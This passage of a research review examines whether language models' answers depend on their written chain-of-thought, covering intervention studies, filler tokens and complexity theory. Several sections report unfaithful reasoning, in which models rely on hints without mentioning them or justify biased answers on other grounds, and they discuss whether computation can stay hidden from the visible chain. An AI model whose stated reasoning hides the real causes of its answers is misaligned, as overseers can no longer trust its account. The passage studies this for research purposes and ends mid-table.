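This is again the posterior average, but without a boundary between chain and answer. Davis and Recht show that common algorithms each increase some function h of the pass rate p. For REINFORCE, h(p) = p. For rejection sampling, h is approximately log p, and for GRPO it is approximately the arcsine of √p.

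They see no reason to prefer any of these functions to p itself. All of them rise with p, so the same solution is best under all of them for a single question, and also for many questions if the model is flexible enough to answer every one correctly. They also doubt that log p is a likelihood when several responses count as correct, since the data don't show which of them occurred. One could treat the checker's approval as the observed event, but it is a condition the user imposes, like V = 1 in a cascade.

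Davis and Recht accept that the choice of function may affect how training proceeds, and say its practical effect is hard to guess. The later MaxRL experiments show that the effect can be large. These experiments support giving more weight to hard questions, which Davis and Recht's account can express equally well. They do not show that likelihood is the right justification for doing so.

*An Expectation-Maximization Perspective on Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (Xu, 2026) mostly redescribes reinforcement learning as EM. Xu proves that exact EM steps never lower the expected reward. But the objective is the logarithm of the average reward over all questions, whereas TRICE averages the logarithms. The posterior therefore still weights each question in proportion to its pass rate, which gives hard questions little weight, as expected reward does. The practical algorithm also gives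 poor chains negative weights, which exact EM never does. On difficult competition problems, it scored 74.2% with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, compared with 73.0% for GRPO. With a 14-billion-parameter model, it scored 80.8% and GRPO scored 81.6%.

Methods that use p(A | Q, T) directly depend on separating the chain from the answer. Tang and colleagues prove that replacing the reward for one sampled answer with this probability never makes the gradient noisier, and their bound requires this separation. The guides used by Phan and by Zhou and Liu also require it, because they generate a chain for an answer that is already known.

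The view's clearest successful prediction is that training on expected reward neglects hard questions. Phan and colleagues derived this from the gradient in 2023, and the MaxRL experiments later supported it. The view did not predict the guide's shortcut of pasting an answer onto reasoning that contradicts it. In theory, the ideal guide is the posterior over chains, which this shortcut approximates very poorly, but the theory does not guarantee that a network trained toward the posterior will reach it.

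## Does the answer depend on the written steps?

Ordinary models can also ignore their chains, as the guide network did when it attached correct answers to contradictory reasoning. Mediation, the assumption that the question influences the answer only through the chain, therefore needs its own test.

### Three causal structures

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *How Likely Do LLMs with CoT Mimic Human Reasoning?*, describe three main ways to connect the question, the chain and the answer:

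- In a causal chain, Q → T → A, the model derives the answer from the written steps alone.
- With a common cause, T ← Q → A, the question produces the steps and the answer separately, and the steps only explain an answer that the model reached in another way.
- In a full connection, the answer draws on both the question and the steps.

The causal chain, the common cause and the full connection all fit the same factorization. Its last factor, p(A | Q, T), reduces to p(A | T) for a causal chain and to p(A | Q) for a common cause, but doesn't simplify for a full connection.

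Ordinary outputs may not be enough to tell which structure a model has. Suppose a model always solves the pens problem by writing "4 × 3 = 12 blue pens, and 12 + 3 = 15" and then answers 15. It may copy 15 from the chain or compute it again from the question, and the text is the same either way. More samples don't help if the model never writes a different chain. But an experimenter can change the last step to "12 + 3 = 16". The answer is then 16 under a causal chain and 15 under a common cause, while a full connection can produce either.

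*How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) sets a strict standard for the first two structures. The answer must depend only on the written step, or only on the question, for every pairing of question and step, including pairings the model would never produce.

Researchers mainly use four interventions:

| Intervention | What the researchers do | What the result means |
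|---|---|---|
| Truncation | Cut the chain short and make the model answer | If the answer stays the same, the model didn't need the missing steps. |
| Mistake | Falsify a step, then keep the rest or let the model rewrite it | If the answer changes, it depends on that step. If not, the model ignored or repaired the error. |
| Paraphrase | Reword the chain without changing its meaning | If accuracy falls, the exact wording carried information. |
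| Hint | Suggest an answer in the prompt | If the model adopts it and the chain doesn't mention it, the chain leaves out a cause of the answer. |

Most of these studies are about faithfulness, the degree to which a chain reflects how the model reached its answer. Mediation is narrower, because a chain can determine the answer and still omit factors that influenced the chain.

### Cutting and corrupting chains

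In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) applied the first three interventions to a 175-billion-parameter model from Anthropic. They sampled 100 chains per question on eight multiple-choice benchmarks. The chains were short, averaging four sentences. For truncation and mistakes, they plotted how often the model kept its original answer against the position of the cut or error. The area above that curve is 0 if the answer never changes and grows as the answer depends more on the chain.

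| Benchmark | Accuracy without chain (%) | Accuracy with chain (%) | Dependence, truncation | Dependence, mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 28 | 43 | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| LogiQA (logic) | 42 | 43 | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| HellaSwag (text completion) | 71 | 66 | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| MMLU (exams in 57 subjects) | 68 | 71 | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 96 | 96 | 0.02 | 0.07 |

The full chain changed the answer more than 60% of the time on AQuA but less than 10% of the time on ARC Easy. Answers can also depend on the chain without becoming much more accurate. LogiQA ranked second to AQuA in how much its answers depended on the chain, yet its accuracy rose by only one point. Paraphrasing the chains hardly affected accuracy, which is evidence against the model hiding information in their wording.

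Bao and colleagues tested whether a model's answer depends on its chain of thought, its instructions, or both. They replaced the chain of thought with a correct or corrupted one, and they reworded the instructions or added a misleading suggestion while keeping the chain of thought fixed. With GPT-3.5 on GSM8K, correct chains of thought raised accuracy from 74.2% to 100%, and those with random numbers lowered it to 1.8%. Changing the instructions had no significant effect, so the researchers classified this case as a causal chain, in which the instructions affect the answer only through the chain of thought.

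The same model showed the opposite pattern when adding large numbers. Accuracy was 78.2% with its own chains, 76.8% with correct ones and 76.4% with corrupted ones, but a misleading suggestion in the prompt lowered it to 22.8%. More than 60% of the model's own incorrect chains were followed by correct answers.

Bao and colleagues tested four models on six tasks and found 4 causal chains, 5 common causes, 10 full connections and 5 cases where neither arrow was significant. These labels are rough, because an effect that misses statistical significance may still exist, and because the researchers changed only the text around the question, not its content. A case they labelled a causal chain could therefore still contain a direct path from the question to the answer.

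The result also depends on how the experimenter corrupts the chain. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, falsified one step, deleted everything after it and let the model continue. On GSM8K problems that Gemma-2-9B had originally solved, this produced a wrong answer only 3.9% of the time. Bao's corrupted chains on the same benchmark almost always led to a wrong answer, but they were complete and contained many wrong numbers, so GPT-3.5 had no chance to correct them. The two experiments also used different models. Bao's experiment tests whether the model reads its answer off a finished chain, while Jia and Mu's tests whether a single error survives further reasoning.

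### Hints that the chain leaves out

Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, added biasing material to prompts, such as worked examples that pointed to a particular option. The models often gave the suggested answer and justified it on other grounds in their chains of thought. Reasoning models have the same problem. According to Jia and Mu, *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) found that when such models relied on a hint, they mentioned it less than 20% of the time. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, found that reasoning models still mention the hints they rely on significantly more often than models without reasoning training.

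An unmentioned hint can still work through the chain, for example by making the model look for arguments in favour of the suggested option. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, separate the two routes. Let T be the chain for the plain question Q, and T_h the chain for the question with the hint, Q_h. If p_h is the probability of the hinted answer, then

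direct effect = p_h(Q_h, T) − p_h(Q, T)

indirect effect = p_h(Q, T_h) − p_h(Q, T)

Suppose the model gives the hinted answer with probability 0.10 when the prompt has no hint. If adding the hint but keeping the original chain raises this to 0.30, the direct effect is 0.20. If removing the hint but using the chain written with it gives 0.45, the indirect effect is 0.35.

In three small models, at least 80% of the chains written before a switched answer didn't mention the hint. But when the hint was a professor's opinion, its indirect effect, through the chain, was above zero for every model and task. This effect was larger than the direct effect in some cases and smaller in others. The direct effect was generally larger when the hint revealed the answer in the prompt's metadata. So the hint often influenced the answer through chains that didn't mention it.

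The labels for individual chains are unreliable, however. The model that classified chains by whether they mentioned the hint had a precision of 36% and a recall of 31%. It therefore flagged about 86% as many chains as actually mentioned the hint (0.31 / 0.36), so the overall rate may be roughly right even though most of the flagged chains did not mention it.

Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, looked for similar behaviour without planting hints. They wrote 4,834 pairs of opposite questions, such as whether the Ajay River is south of Salar de Arizaro and whether Salar de Arizaro is south of the Ajay River. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered no to the first question in 198 of 200 attempts, on the grounds that the river is in India, in the Northern Hemisphere, and the salar is in Argentina, in the Southern. It also answered no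 to the second in 126 of 200 attempts, sometimes with the argument that the places are too far apart for the comparison to make sense.

The researchers counted a pair of questions as unfaithful if accuracy on the two differed by at least 50 percentage points and the errors matched a general bias toward yes or no. The rate of unfaithful pairs was 13.49% for GPT-4o-mini, 0.37% for DeepSeek R1 and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking.

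These contradictions are compatible with mediation, because each answer may follow from its chain while a bias toward "no" influences which facts and arguments the chain contains. The bias would then be in the distribution over chains, p(T | Q). The contradictions may also arise without bias, if rewording a question changes which facts the language model recalls, although Arcuschin and colleagues found signs of the bias in the model's internal states before the reasoning began.

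### Which sentences carry weight

In long chains, some sentences may matter far more than others. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) studied 20 chains from a 14-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. The chains averaged 144 sentences and came from ten competition problems that the model solved 25 to 75% of the time.

The researchers measured each sentence's importance in two ways. First, they stopped the chain before and after the sentence, forced an answer 100 times at each point and compared the answers. Sentences that carry out calculations had the largest effect. Second, they let the model finish the chain 100 times from just after the sentence and 100 times from just before it. Of the chains restarted before it, they kept only those in which the model wrote a sentence with a different meaning in its place. By this measure, plans and moments of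 doubt, such as a decision to go back and check, mattered more than calculations.

The results differ because a plan can make the later calculations almost inevitable. Once the model has written a plan to convert a number to binary, it will probably do so even if one sentence of the conversion is missing. If the model is forced to answer before it does the calculation, the plan appears to have no effect. Forced answers track what Zhou, Rong and Lin call the commitment, whereas completed chains track the verdict.

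*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) also measures how individual steps change the expected outcome. Without a hint, chains from the small reasoning model Qwen3-1.7B usually contained at least one step that durably changed the expected outcome by 0.1 or more, but with a hint, most contained none. The hint seems to settle the result in advance, but the model may still be using the chain, because the hint may make every possible chain lead to the same answer.

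### Does dependence grow with difficulty?

A common reply to these findings is that the answer must depend on the written steps when a problem is too hard for the model to solve without them. Lanham and colleagues tested this with sums of 2 to 16 numbers. Writing a chain changed the answer less often on easier sums and in larger models. On seven of their eight standard benchmarks, it also changed a 13-billion-parameter model's answers more often than the 175-billion-parameter model's.

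Jia and Mu's experiment with single false steps gives a similar picture for Gemma and Llama:

| Accuracy (%) / inserted errors that led to a wrong answer (%) | GSM8K | MMLU | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 86.5 / 3.9 | 74.8 / 22.3 | 57.9 / 40.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.3 / 12.4 | 40.8 / 62.8 | 40.1 / 65.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | 38.5 / 5.1 | 52.4 / 2.7 | 20.2 / 16.8 |

Differences in the type of error between benchmarks don't explain the trend. Within MMLU, where the format and the types of error were the same, Gemma's rate still ranged from 7.5% on high-school psychology to 53.7% on global facts. Scoring mistakes do exaggerate the trend. In a random sample that two people checked, the rates were 0% on GSM8K, 15% on MMLU and 24% on BIG-Bench Hard.

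The DeepSeek model doesn't fit the trend. It was less accurate than Gemma on all three benchmarks but much less likely to carry a planted error through to its answer on MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard. Jia and Mu attribute this to a habit of self-checking learned during reasoning training. Resistance to a planted error therefore doesn't prove that a model could have solved the problem without a chain.

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied two much larger reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, in *Reasoning Theater*. At each point in a chain, they made the model answer immediately, predicted its final answer from its internal states, and had another model judge whether the text had reached a conclusion. On MMLU questions, the forced answers and the predictions were accurate almost from the start, long before the text reached a conclusion. On GPQA Diamond, all three methods began near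 chance and improved gradually. Ending the chain once the internal states gave a confident prediction saved up to 80% of the tokens on MMLU but only 30% on GPQA Diamond, with similar accuracy.

Two other studies from 2026 also found that the written steps matter more on harder problems. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* found fewer influential steps on GSM8K and MATH-500 than on the harder AIME problems, where almost every chain had at least one. In *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, dependence on the chain rose with the difficulty of clinical questions (a rank correlation of 0.41), though only 23 of the 150 questions counted as hard.

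The answer may depend less on the written steps when the model has another way to reach it. In *Breaking the Chain*, Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026) had 12 models write a structured intermediate result that fully determines the answer, such as a grading checklist or a record of a program's variables, and then edited that result. On a task that asks for a program's output, the answers of the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3, with its reasoning mode off, matched its own record 66% of the time, but matched the record both before and after the edit only 24% of the time. The model could still work out the output from the code in the prompt. In chemistry grading, where the score is the sum of the checklist items, the strongest models' match rates fell by only 6 to 13 percentage points in the same comparison.

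The evidence is less clear for individual questions. In *The Reliance Hypothesis*, Resck, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave four small models the same exam questions in eight languages and replaced one word of each chain with its opposite. On questions mainly requiring knowledge, the replacement affected the probability of 4% of answers in English and 35% in Yoruba, a language with far less training text. That fits the reply, since the models presumably know less in Yoruba. On questions mainly requiring reasoning, average dependence on the chain hardly varied with the amount of training text in the language.

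Within a single language, however, less confident answers depended on the chain no more than confident ones. The correlation between average confidence and dependence was −0.97 across languages but −0.01 within them. This is weaker evidence against the reply than it seems, because the researchers measured confidence after the model had written the chain. By then the median answer had a probability of about 1, which reveals little about whether the model could have answered without the chain. The Yoruba figures also come from a selected sample, since only 35% of the responses were usable.

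*RFEval* (2026) inserted false reasoning and found that accuracy didn't predict whether a model's answer followed its stated reasoning. But its analysis adjusted for differences between tasks, which removes much of the contrast between easy and hard tasks. Together, the studies support the reply for whole benchmarks but don't settle whether it holds for single questions. They also don't cover the strongest current models. Outsiders can't edit the chains of GPT-6.2, for example, because OpenAI doesn't return the raw reasoning text.

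### Making the answer depend on the steps

Developers can also prevent a model from bypassing the intermediate result by having a program compute the answer from it. When Somov and colleagues did this, most of the failures to follow edits disappeared. Telling the models more firmly to follow the edited result helped only a little.

Least-to-most prompting can have a similar effect when the requests for sub-answers leave out the original question. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) compared ordinary chains with two kinds of decomposition. Mistakes in the reasoning changed the final answer most often when the model had answered the subquestions in separate contexts, less often with decomposition in a single context, and least often with ordinary chains.

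### The sum over chains under partial mediation

Suppose a model answers the pens question from its chain half the time and directly from the question otherwise, and that its direct answer is 15 with probability 0.30. After a correct chain, it answers 15 with probability 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.65. After the chain that forgets the red pens, the probability is 0.15. Correct chains have a total probability of 0.60, so the answer marginal is

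0.60 × 0.65 + 0.40 × 0.15 = 0.45

The sum over chains is still exact, because p(A | Q, T) can depend on both the question and the chain. The share of sampled answers that are 15 still approaches 0.45, so votes still estimate the marginal.

The posterior over chains also remains correct, but it is less useful for training. The chain that omits the red pens now accounts for 0.06 / 0.45, or 13%, of the chains that precede the answer 15, and a method that keeps every chain with a correct answer would keep it too. If the answer did not depend on the chain at all, the posterior would equal p(T | Q), and a correct answer would give no evidence about which chains are good.

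The formula does not establish that the content of the steps causes the gains. In this example, writing a chain raises the probability of 15 from 0.30 to 0.45, and the content produces the whole gain. A model that ignored the content would have the same marginal probability if writing any tokens, even meaningless ones, raised its direct probability of 15 to 0.45. Prystawski's account, in which each written value improves the next estimate, therefore needs support from interventions on the specific task. Lanham's tests, which inserted mistakes into chains, provide some support for AQuA, where chains raised accuracy by 15 points and the mistakes often changed the answer. On ARC Easy, chains barely improved accuracy and mistakes in them rarely changed the answer.

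## Is the benefit in what the steps say or in the extra computation?

If direct answers are worse because of gaps in the training data, better data should fix the problem. But they may instead be worse because a transformer passes its input through a fixed number of layers before it produces a token, however hard the question is. Each layer can do many operations at once, but a calculation that must be done in order may need more steps than there are layers. If the model writes down an intermediate result, that result becomes part of the input, and the model can use it from the first layer onward when it computes the next token.

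### A row of cards

Suppose five cards lie in a row in the order A B C D E. Each instruction is a list of five numbers, the old positions of the cards that move to first place, second place and so on. The task is to decide whether the cards are in their original order after the last instruction.

| Instruction | Row afterwards |
|---|---|
| 2 3 1 5 4 | B C A E D |
| 2 1 3 5 4 | C B A D E |
| 1 3 2 4 5 | C A B D E |
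| 2 3 1 4 5 | A B C D E |

A model that writes out the row after every instruction needs only the previous row and the next instruction at each step, however long the list is. A model that answers at once has to combine all the instructions within its layers. It can merge neighboring pairs of instructions in parallel, then merge the results in the same way. Each round halves the list, so 1,024 instructions take ten rounds. Longer lists need more rounds, but the model has a fixed number of layers.

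With two cards, each instruction swaps them or leaves them alone, and the row is back in order if the number of swaps is even. This is the parity problem, and a network that can count precisely can solve it in a fixed number of layers. With five cards, the order of the instructions matters too, and complexity theorists conjecture that no fixed number of layers is enough.

### What transformers can compute with and without steps

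Theorists state such limits in terms of circuits, which are networks of logical gates. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of fixed depth and polynomial size can solve with AND, OR, NOT and majority gates. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), a survey, reports that essentially all known results place transformers without a chain of thought inside TC⁰. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how much written steps add for an input of length n:

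| Number of written steps | Problems the transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | Only problems that need memory proportional to log n |
| About n | At least every problem for a machine with a fixed number of states |
| Any fixed power of n | Exactly those in P, which a computer can solve in polynomial time |

The card problem needs a machine with 120 states, one for each order of the cards, so a transformer with about n steps can solve it. It is among the hardest problems in a class called NC¹, so a transformer without steps cannot solve it if TC⁰ and NC¹ differ. If the classes L and NL differ, a transformer with log n steps cannot decide whether a path of arrows connects two points in a graph. The proofs that steps help also assume an idealized form of attention and a slightly modified normalization.

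Merrill and Sabharwal credit Feng and colleagues (2023) with the earlier, narrower result that chains of thought let transformers solve a modular arithmetic problem they probably cannot solve otherwise.

*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) considers networks that round every number to a fixed number of digits, as real hardware does. Without steps, these networks can solve only problems in AC⁰, a smaller class without majority gates. No AC⁰ circuit family can decide parity for inputs of every length, so the proof that steps help doesn't depend on an unproven conjecture. The paper also proves that T steps are enough to simulate any circuit with T gates. Each token is the output of one gate, and the network reads that gate's inputs from the question and earlier tokens.

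Their argument for why log n steps add so little uses something close to the sum over chains. A chain of ten yes-or-no tokens has 1,024 possible versions. For an input of length 1,024, a circuit can try all of them in parallel and keep the one in which every token matches what the network would have written. A chain of 1,024 such tokens has 2¹⁰²⁴ versions, far too many to try in parallel. A fixed-depth circuit can therefore enumerate the chains only when they are too short to add any power.

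These theorems all concern inputs of unlimited length and weights that exist in principle but that training may not find. A network with dozens of layers might perform ten rounds of merging, so the theorems don't show that an ordinary word problem is too long for a single pass.

### The same information without the feedback

Examples with chains also give a network more information during training, which could explain their advantage. To test this, Li, Liu and colleagues trained one group of small transformers on only the instructions and answers of the card problem, and a second group to write the row after each instruction. They trained a third group with "hints", which required the network to predict the current row at each instruction without reading its predictions back as input. The hints contain the same intermediate results as the chains but add no serial computation.

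Only the networks that wrote chains solved the problem well. Without chains, accuracy mostly stayed near 20%, no better than guessing a number from 1 to 5. For addition modulo 7, which lies in TC⁰, shallow networks with hints did well on inputs of moderate length, but chains worked better, especially on long inputs.

The experiment also distinguishes the computational account from the locality account of Prystawski and colleagues. In their Bayes nets, a network trained on examples containing both distant variables could learn to predict one from the other directly. The card networks received fresh examples at every training step, each with the full list and the right answer, but still failed to predict the answer directly. Every list has exactly one right answer, so a correct direct distribution exists, but the networks could not compute it.

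Averaging over chains also has no effect in the card problem. Each list of instructions has one correct sequence of rows, T*, and a well-trained model writes it with probability 1, so sampling more chains would produce the same text again. The marginal probability of the answer then has a single term, p(A | Q, T*).

In harder problems where chains do vary, many short chains may still be a poor substitute for a long one. *Let Me Think!* (2025) shows that one long chain can be as effective as exponentially many short ones on a graph-connectivity task. But the serial steps don't have to be text. According to *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025), transformers that repeatedly feed their internal states through the same layers can do any deterministic computation that a chain of the same length can.

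### Dots in place of steps

If the benefit comes from the extra computation, meaningless text might provide it too. In 2022, Wei and colleagues had a model write a row of dots before its answer, and it did no better than when it answered directly. Lanham and colleagues got the same result in 2023.

Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, looked for a task on which such filler tokens should help. In their 3SUM task, the network gets a list of entries such as 05, 75, 22 and 13 and has to determine whether any three add up to zero in every digit, ignoring carries. Here 75, 22 and 13 do, because 7 + 2 + 1 and 5 + 2 + 3 both equal 10. With filler, each dot can add a different pair without needing another dot's result. One dot, for example, adds 75 and 22 to get 97. The next layer checks whether any entry completes one of these sums, and 13 completes 97.

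The researchers trained a four-layer transformer with 34 million parameters on 10 million examples. On lists of six three-digit entries, it learned the task with or without filler. On lists of twelve, accuracy was 100% with filler and close to chance, at 66%, without it, even though the network without filler trained for five times as many passes through the data. On a second task, counting matching pairs in disguised numbers, accuracy was 95.1% with chains of thought, 93.6% with filler and 78.7% with neither.

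The network learned to use the dots only when training also demonstrated the parallel method explicitly. Half of the examples contained dots, and the other half contained chains that wrote out every pairwise sum. When the network saw only examples with dots, accuracy on lists of 14 stayed at about 71%, the same as without filler. Chains in which earlier results determined what to compute next didn't help either, and in eight of nine runs the network transferred nothing from them to the dots. Most human reasoning is serial in this way, which may be why the models of 2022 and 2023 had not learned to use filler from ordinary text.

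Written steps can do things that filler cannot. Adding a polynomial number of dots makes the equivalent circuit wider but no deeper, so the network remains inside TC⁰. In the card problem, the written step "C B A D E" gives the next position the current order of the cards, which a dot does not.

### Filler in frontier models

More recent models can use filler without special training. Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, tested 13 models on arithmetic with five to seven nested operations and on multiplying four-digit numbers. The models had to answer without writing out any reasoning, either straight after the question or after the numbers from 1 to 100. The prompt included ten worked examples in the same format.

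| Accuracy (%), without filler / with filler | Nested arithmetic | Multiplication |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8 / 57.0 | 71.8 / 81.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0 / 61.7 | 96.0 / 97.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5 / 32.7 | 70.6 / 77.9 |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.0 / 9.7 | 69.6 / 69.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8 / 99.9 | 98.5 / 100.0 |

Claude Opus 4.6 had the largest gain, 30 points on nested arithmetic. But the model had to write the filler itself because the researchers couldn't insert it into the reply, so the figure may reflect which replies they could use. The same caution applies to GPT-5.5, but its near-perfect direct answers suggest that a recent model can do several dependent operations in a single pass.

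Better accuracy with filler doesn't prove that the model computes anything at the filler positions. In one multiplication test without worked examples, Baherwani and colleagues prevented those positions in Qwen3-235B from reading any earlier text, including the question. Filler still improved accuracy, so the gain must have come from something else, perhaps a shift in positions or attention. The choice of filler also affects accuracy for reasons unrelated to extra computation. Lists of animals or fruits lowered Qwen3.5-397B's multiplication accuracy from 90.6% to nearly zero, often because the model stopped giving short answers.

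*Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) examines the internals of two large open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. One task has questions such as "If ab = 51 and da = 2ab − 21, what is 3da − 79?" The intermediate values are 102, 81 and 243, and the answer is 164. Filler raised DeepSeek's accuracy on this task from 31% to 61% and Kimi's from 18% to 36%. Filler placed before the question didn't help on any of the paper's tasks.

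The researchers could read intermediate values from the models' internal states at the filler positions. To test whether the answer depended on these states, they copied the states from a run on one question into a run on another. This changed DeepSeek's answer to the equations 34.7% of the time, usually to a wrong one, and in 6.4% of cases the model gave the other question's answer. So on these tasks, the models do some of the computation at the filler positions.

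The computation with filler dots looked different from a chain of thought. The intermediate values appeared in order from earlier to later layers, as they did when the model answered immediately, but were spread over more positions. When DeepSeek wrote out its reasoning, each value appeared in its internal states just before the model wrote it. This fits the theory that filler allows more parallel computation in a single pass without adding sequential steps.

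Filler also affects the results on chained facts. Without written reasoning, Gemini 3 Pro answered 34% of the three-link questions when given 300 counting tokens but only 18% with no filler, according to Brauer and colleagues. Earlier work cited by Baherwani and colleagues found that repeating the question can also help. In Baherwani and colleagues' own tests, which used synthetic tasks, the gains from filler were small compared with those from a written chain.

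Researchers disagree about whether training can strengthen the effect. Baherwani and colleagues could not produce a lasting benefit in Qwen3-235B through fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. *Unlocking the Working Memory of Large Language Models for Latent Reasoning* (2026) reports that filler inside fixed blocks of tokens can become an effective workspace, and *Thinking Without Words* (2026) describes models trained to reason with tokens that have no meaning in ordinary language.

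### Training on chains from the wrong problem

Instead of dots, which contain no steps, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) used detailed steps from a different problem in *Beyond Semantics*. They trained transformers of about 380 million parameters from scratch to find paths through mazes on a 30 × 30 grid. Each of the 500,000 training examples contained a maze, a record of how A*, a standard search algorithm, searched it, and a correct path. In a second version of the data, they shuffled the records so that each maze was paired with the record from a different maze.

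One training set contained mazes with corridors and no loops, and the other contained mazes with randomly placed walls. Neither set included caves, so they were a new maze type.

| Accuracy (%) | Corridors, tested on corridors | Corridors, tested on caves | Random walls, tested on random walls | Random walls, tested on caves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No search record | 10.0 | 0.1 | – | – |
| Correct records | 79.9 | 0.0 | 56.2 | 62.1 |
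| Swapped records | 83.3 | 11.7 | 89.1 | 95.4 |

The models trained on swapped records never wrote a valid search for the maze they were given, yet they found paths at least as often as the others in all four comparisons. Reinforcement learning widened the gap on corridors to 9.9 percentage points (99.5% against 89.6%). It also raised the accuracy of the model trained on correct records of random-wall mazes from 56.2% to 89.1%, while the share of its correct answers that followed a valid search fell from 81.1% to 43.4%.

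In the swapped data, the record is independent of both the maze and the path. A model can do no better than write a typical search for some maze and then find the path from the question, so the record serves as filler. The record may also help mainly during training, by teaching the network which cells are neighbours. The comparison with models that saw no records doesn't separate these two effects.

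Swapping only some of the records gave worse results than swapping none or all of them. Valmeekam and colleagues conclude that consistency matters more than correctness. A model trained on a mixture has to learn when a record is reliable, while one trained on fully swapped data can always ignore the record.

In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) studied a larger, pretrained model, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. They fine-tuned it on 4,618 correct chains from a reasoning model, or on altered versions of such chains, and averaged its accuracy over four mathematics benchmarks.

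| Chains used for fine-tuning | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 56.7 |
| Correct chains | 66.3 |
| Chains with wrong final answers | 63.1 |
| 70% of digits replaced at random | 62.0 |
| All digits replaced at random | 2.7 |
| All steps in random order | 56.1 |
| All steps taken from other problems | 44.5 |

The researchers conclude that the structure of a chain matters and the content of its steps has minimal impact. The two results with random digits don't support a claim that strong. If 70% of the digits are random, the correct digit still appears 37% of the time (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1), and each wrong digit only 7% of the time. A model that learned these frequencies and chose the most likely digit would write correct arithmetic. When all the digits are random, every digit is equally likely, so the model can't learn from the data which one is right. The collapse to 2.7% may also have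 a simpler cause if the researchers also randomized the final answers.

Steps from other problems made Qwen worse than it had been before fine-tuning, while swapped records did no harm in the mazes. Qwen had probably already learned to use what it writes, so disconnected steps hurt its performance. The maze networks started from random weights and could learn from the beginning to ignore the record. But Valmeekam and colleagues found largely similar results when they fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on the mazes, so prior language training alone doesn't explain the difference. The task may matter too, because a maze description contains everything needed to find the path, and the path is a long series of written moves.

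These studies alter the chains used in training. Putting faulty examples in a prompt or editing a chain the model has just written is a different test, because neither changes the model's weights.

### What a latent-variable model would need

To cover the card problem, the latent-variable model must include a limit on computation. Let F be the set of distributions that the network can compute in one pass. The distributions for the direct answer and for each token of the chain must be in F. The answer marginal combines many passes, so it can lie outside F. When it does, the direct answer's distribution cannot match it, and coherence fails for lack of computing power even if the data are complete.

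For filler, the model has to include the number of extra tokens, N. If their content makes no difference, then p(A | Q, T) = p(A | Q, N), and the marginal becomes

p(A | Q) = Σ_N p(N | Q) × p(A | Q, N)

With a fixed number of dots, this sum also has a single term. Swapped records fit the same formula if only their length matters.

With these additions, the model predicts that replacing the written rows with dots should reduce accuracy to chance on long card problems, but that a network trained on the parallel method should still solve 3SUM. Both predictions come from F, however, and would be the same without the sum over chains.

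The sum over chains matters when different samples contain different chains. After a fixed row of dots, only the answer is random, so for a one-token answer, a large majority vote gives the same result as greedy decoding. But voting over written chains made PaLM much more accurate on GSM8K than using a single greedy chain. When each chain nearly determines its answer, as Qwen's did on GPQA Diamond, the votes differ because the chains differ. The written text must then influence the answer, though not necessarily through its apparent meaning.

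## On which tasks and chain lengths do the model's predictions fail?

If intermediate steps let a language model use knowledge or computation that its direct answers leave out, they should help on any question with intermediate structure. *To CoT or not to CoT?* (Sprague, Yin and colleagues, 2024) collected from 110 papers 1,218 comparisons of chain-of-thought prompting with direct answers. Chains raised scores by an average of 14.2 points on symbolic tasks such as sorting words or finding shortest paths, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On all other tasks, the average score was 56.8 with chains and 56.1 without.

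Sprague and colleagues then tested 14 models on 20 datasets and found the same pattern. On the MMLU exam questions, up to 95% of the total gain came from questions where the question or the response contained an equals sign. On mathematics and formal logic, chains mainly helped the models carry out a plan they had already written. An equation or logic solver carried out the same plans better.

Chains brought no overall improvement on MuSiQue, even though its questions link several facts, which is the structure that Prystawski's locality account describes. One can explain this afterwards, because steps add nothing if the model lacks one of the facts or can already combine them. But the account gave no basis for predicting that chains would help with arithmetic and not with MuSiQue.

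### Tasks where steps lower accuracy

Psychologists know of tasks that people do worse when they put their thinking into words. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024) used these in *Mind Your Step (by Step)* to look for tasks where chains would hurt language models. In one, artificial grammar learning, the model sees 15 strings of letters generated by hidden rules and decides whether a new string follows the same rules. In another, the model picks out a face from five that all fit the same verbal description.

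In a third task, the model learns yes-or-no labels for ten vehicles by guessing and getting feedback, in up to 15 passes through the list. One feature agrees with the label 80% of the time, and each vehicle has a unique color that identifies it.

| Task | Model | Direct answers | With chains |
|---|---|---|---|
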